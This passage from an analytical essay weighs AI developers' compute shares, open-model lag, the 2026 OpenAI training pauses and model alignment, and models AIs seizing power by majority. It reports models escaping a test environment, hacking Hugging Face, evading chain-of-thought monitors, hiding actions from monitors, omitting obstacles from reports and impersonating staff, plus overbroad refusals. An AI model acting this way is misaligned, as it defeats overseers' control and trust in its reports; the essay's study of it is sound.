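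| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% | 4% |

The last column assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide. That total comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, which allows about three months between the sale of a chip and its first use. The five developers together used less than 40% of the total.

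The ranges are widest for DeepMind and Meta because outsiders don't know how Google and Meta divide their chips between AI research and other uses. Epoch AI acknowledges some guesswork in the models behind *AI Chip Users* (2026), which doesn't yet cover Chinese developers.

Suppose each developer's AI acted independently and controlled that developer's compute, and that any group with more than half of the five developers' total could seize the rest. The Shapley value would then give the OpenAI and DeepMind AIs 30% of the power each, and the other three about 13% each. SpaceXAI's AI would have as much power as Anthropic's despite having half the compute. But if DeepMind has 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which is within its estimated range, the Anthropic AI's share rises to 23% and the SpaceXAI AI's falls to 7%. An error in one company's chip count can nearly double the estimated power of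 another company's AI, so these estimates are too rough to predict who would win a majority game.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their AI chips from cloud companies. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together own more than 70%. Epoch AI put their combined share at 63% in early 2024. An AI that worked through Anthropic would therefore depend mainly on Google and Amazon, and either could remove it from the chips they own. SpaceX now also rents some of its capacity to its rivals Anthropic and Google.

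Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI compute at the end of 2025, without counting smuggled chips or computers they rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* counts by location instead, and puts about 10% of the AI compute installed since 2022 in China and 72% in the United States. Smuggling probably explains much of the difference between 5% and 10%. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, but the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

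China can't easily make up the difference with its own chips. Epoch expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips.

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the US government raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. OpenAI's actual share was about 11% at the end of 2025, and the US government could multiply that by six or seven by giving it every AI chip in the country. It could therefore matter far more whether the developer a government backs has a human-aligned AI than which developer has slightly more compute today.

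### How far behind the followers are

More compute doesn't always mean a better model. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its *Our latest work*, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores in November 2026. Yet DeepMind probably used about a third more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025.

Open-weight models are the closest thing today to less constrained rivals. Anyone can download one, run it, and retrain it to ignore its developer's safeguards. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An estimate from October 2025 put the lag at around three months.

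The lag is longer on some tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for reasoning about IKEA assembly from photographs of half-built furniture. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But outside companies often run the open models in private tests, and if they run them badly, the gap will look larger than it is.

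So the less constrained models are behind at the moment. This doesn't mean constraints are harmless, because the leaders also have much more money and compute. China's six leading AI firms, for example, earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

The followers are closer than the gap in compute would suggest. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If compute doubles every nine months, a sevenfold gap equals about two years of growth, but open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are only four to seven months behind on most of these measures. Copying is a likely reason. Through distillation, a follower can train its own model on the answers of a leader's model, which saves it much of the work of making the same discoveries itself.

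Training a model on a leading model's answers, known as distillation, is a real example of strategy-stealing, and it is encouraging for a human-aligned AI that falls behind in compute. But it works because the leaders sell their models' answers to the public. OpenAI has been strengthening its protections against unauthorised distillation, and an unaligned AI with no customers could stop answering outsiders.

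A follower can also do a lot of damage before it catches up. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. In bargaining terms, a weak AI with this ability may be unlikely to win a fight but still able to make it very harmful to people.

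### Turning months into shares

A four-month lag matters more when the leaders are growing faster. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of newly sold chips has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold a year according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's own supply quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, equivalent to doubling every six months.

The table shows what share of two parties' combined resources one party would hold if it were delayed but otherwise equal to the other. The last column is hypothetical and uses the monthly doubling from the growth examples.

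| Delay | Doubling every 9 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 days | 49% | 49% | 44% |
| 25 days | 48% | 48% | 36% |
| 4 months | 42% | 39% | 6% |
| 7 months | 37% | 31% | 0.8% |

At today's pace, an AI four months behind would still have around 40% of the resources. But this estimate treats a lag in test scores as a lag in resources, which is a loose approximation. China is about two years behind by compute but well under a year behind by test scores, and nobody knows which would matter more in a fight between AIs.

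### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites these two developments as the reasons for the company's new safeguards.

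On 18 August, OpenAI said that it had paused for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, the work that prepares models for release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never paused parts of its development over safety until then. OpenAI's rules had committed it to pausing at the Critical threshold, so it was at least partly keeping a promise.

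The second pause covered more of OpenAI's work. In September a research model exploited a configuration error and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, resuming on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It also scrapped the release of an upgraded model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI released its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

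When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic saw no need to follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its guardrails already prevent the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause.

Little evidence suggests that the pauses let rivals overtake OpenAI. After the pauses ended, OpenAI still had one of the two models at the top of Epoch's index. It also claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of multistep professional work, at a fraction of the cost. By November, Anthropic was about to go public while OpenAI had postponed its own listing until the next year, but companies delay listings for many reasons.

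Anthropic's spending on compute is growing faster than OpenAI's, about fourfold a year compared with threefold. That trend began well before the summer, so the pauses can't explain it. Measured in doublings per year, OpenAI's spending is growing about 21% more slowly, which is the gap that the highest alignment cost in the growth examples would produce. If ordinary business differences are this large, we couldn't detect an alignment cost of 2% or 3% by comparing companies' growth.

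The two OpenAI pauses add up to 25 days, about a fifth of the four-month lead over open-weight models. Losing 25 days once would matter little at present growth rates. But if a developer paused for 25 days every year and its rivals never paused, it would lose about 7% of its growth. Over 44 doublings, its share would fall from 50% to 11%.

This probably overstates what OpenAI lost. Much of its other work continued during the August pause. In September it used the time to have teams of AI agents attack its own defences, and they found flaws it would have needed to fix eventually. Developers that fall behind can also recover lost time by copying, as the open-weight developers do.

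The restrictions that stayed in place after the pauses may delay research more than the pauses did. OpenAI resumed training only after cutting off its models' internet access and tightening its monitoring. If these restrictions slow its research by 5%, the delay will exceed 11 days after about seven months and keep growing.

A developer loses no share by slowing down if everyone else slows down equally. Axios reports that all the leading American developers now talk about "pacing" and have signed a joint letter on it, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is stopping. Companies answer to customers, courts and governments, which gives them reasons to slow down together, but unaligned AIs might have none of those reasons.

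A company that pauses also keeps its chips, and a rival that attacked its data centres during the pause would be committing a crime. An independent AI might lose everything to its rivals while it paused. We therefore can't judge from the experience of 2026 whether the losses from restraint would be bearable once AIs no longer relied on human laws to protect their property.

### The cost of safety in normal times

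Developers also use compute for safety when nothing has gone wrong. OpenAI now monitors its models widely for misaligned behaviour, including inside the company, and says this takes substantial compute, according to *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*. If monitoring takes a tenth of one developer's compute and an equally large rival does no monitoring, the first developer has 47% of the compute the two have left for other uses.

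Refusals also have a downside. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as high-risk, including some requests that have both harmless and harmful uses. This must sometimes inconvenience an honest security researcher, who may then take the work to a model with weaker safeguards.

To measure how safety training affects capability, we would want to compare two copies of the same model, one trained for safety and one not. Comparing one release with the next can't isolate that effect. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is also more capable, so alignment and capability can improve together. But without the safety training, Astra might have been even more capable, or it might have been less capable, since learning to follow instructions carefully is useful in most jobs.

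Customers want some of what we call safety. OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra back because it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what kind of work it had done. A company has little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions and describes its work poorly. OpenAI later advertised that GPT-6.2's documents and spreadsheets followed the user's directions more closely.

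Demand for reliable models is still largely unmet. When Epoch tried six models on real tasks from its own work, none of them, including the two that lead its index, met the standard it expects of employees. A developer that solved the reliability problem could earn a lot of money and buy more compute, so the alignment cost of some kinds of safety work may be negative.

But customers only reward what they notice. In Anthropic's market experiment, people with the weaker agent rated their deals as highly as people with the stronger one did. An AI that served its users well while secretly wanting something else could sell as well as a human-aligned AI for as long as it needed customers.

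### How aligned the leading models are

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at respecting security boundaries and staying within what people had authorised. A critic of those tests argues that behaviour on everyday tasks can't support general claims about alignment, and makes the same complaint about Anthropic. The criticism seems right for a settlement among AIs, because good behaviour while sorting email doesn't show how a model would act if it could take a share of the galaxies, and no test can convincingly offer it that chance.

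The newer model hasn't clearly improved. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. One of the two reasons OpenAI gave for holding GPT-6.1 back was that it communicated poorly about its work, so GPT-6.2 may still have a version of the same fault. A negotiator with this habit might report that it had won people a quarter of space but not mention that nobody could check the successor meant to enforce the deal.

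GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. In some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. thezvi concludes that OpenAI is losing ground even though the scores are similar, because tests get less reliable as models get better at recognising them. Similar scores are therefore weaker evidence of similar alignment, though they are still some evidence.

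Monitoring of real work has gaps as well. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a review by two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, though the reviewers hadn't verified this. Agents have also misbehaved outside OpenAI's own tests. In October, agents in an outside company's alignment evaluation probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff.

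An agent that breaks into a computer to finish a job is still doing something a person asked for, though by means that person would probably forbid, so these incidents don't show that today's models are like paperclip maximisers. But an agent that cares about finishing the job, or scoring well on it, resembles the AI in Mohseni's model that pursues a measurable stand-in for human welfare. In the introduction's example, the AIs spent 80% of their settlement share as people would wish. We are far from being able to determine, by testing current models, whether that figure should be 80%, 20% or zero.

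### Whose instructions come first

The leading developers publish rules about whom their models should obey. Broadly, the developer's own rules come first, then the instructions of the business that builds a product on the model, then those of the user. For example, Astra is more cautious with flagged users because OpenAI's judgement about a user overrides the user's request, which is sensible when the request could lead to a cyberattack.

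Everyone else is outside this ordering. They give the model no instructions, so their interests count only as far as the developer's rules require the model to respect them and the model complies. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. An AI company's agents can affect organisations that aren't its customers.

If an AI took the same order of loyalties into a settlement, its developer would have the first claim on whatever it won. The developer's position would be similar to that of the committee that controls Safer-4 in *AI 2027*, except that the committee includes government officials and a company's management need not. The developer could share the winnings with everyone, and the AI's rules might even require it to insist on this, but most people have no say in writing those rules. All five developers in the compute table are American, and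 about 96% of people live outside the United States.
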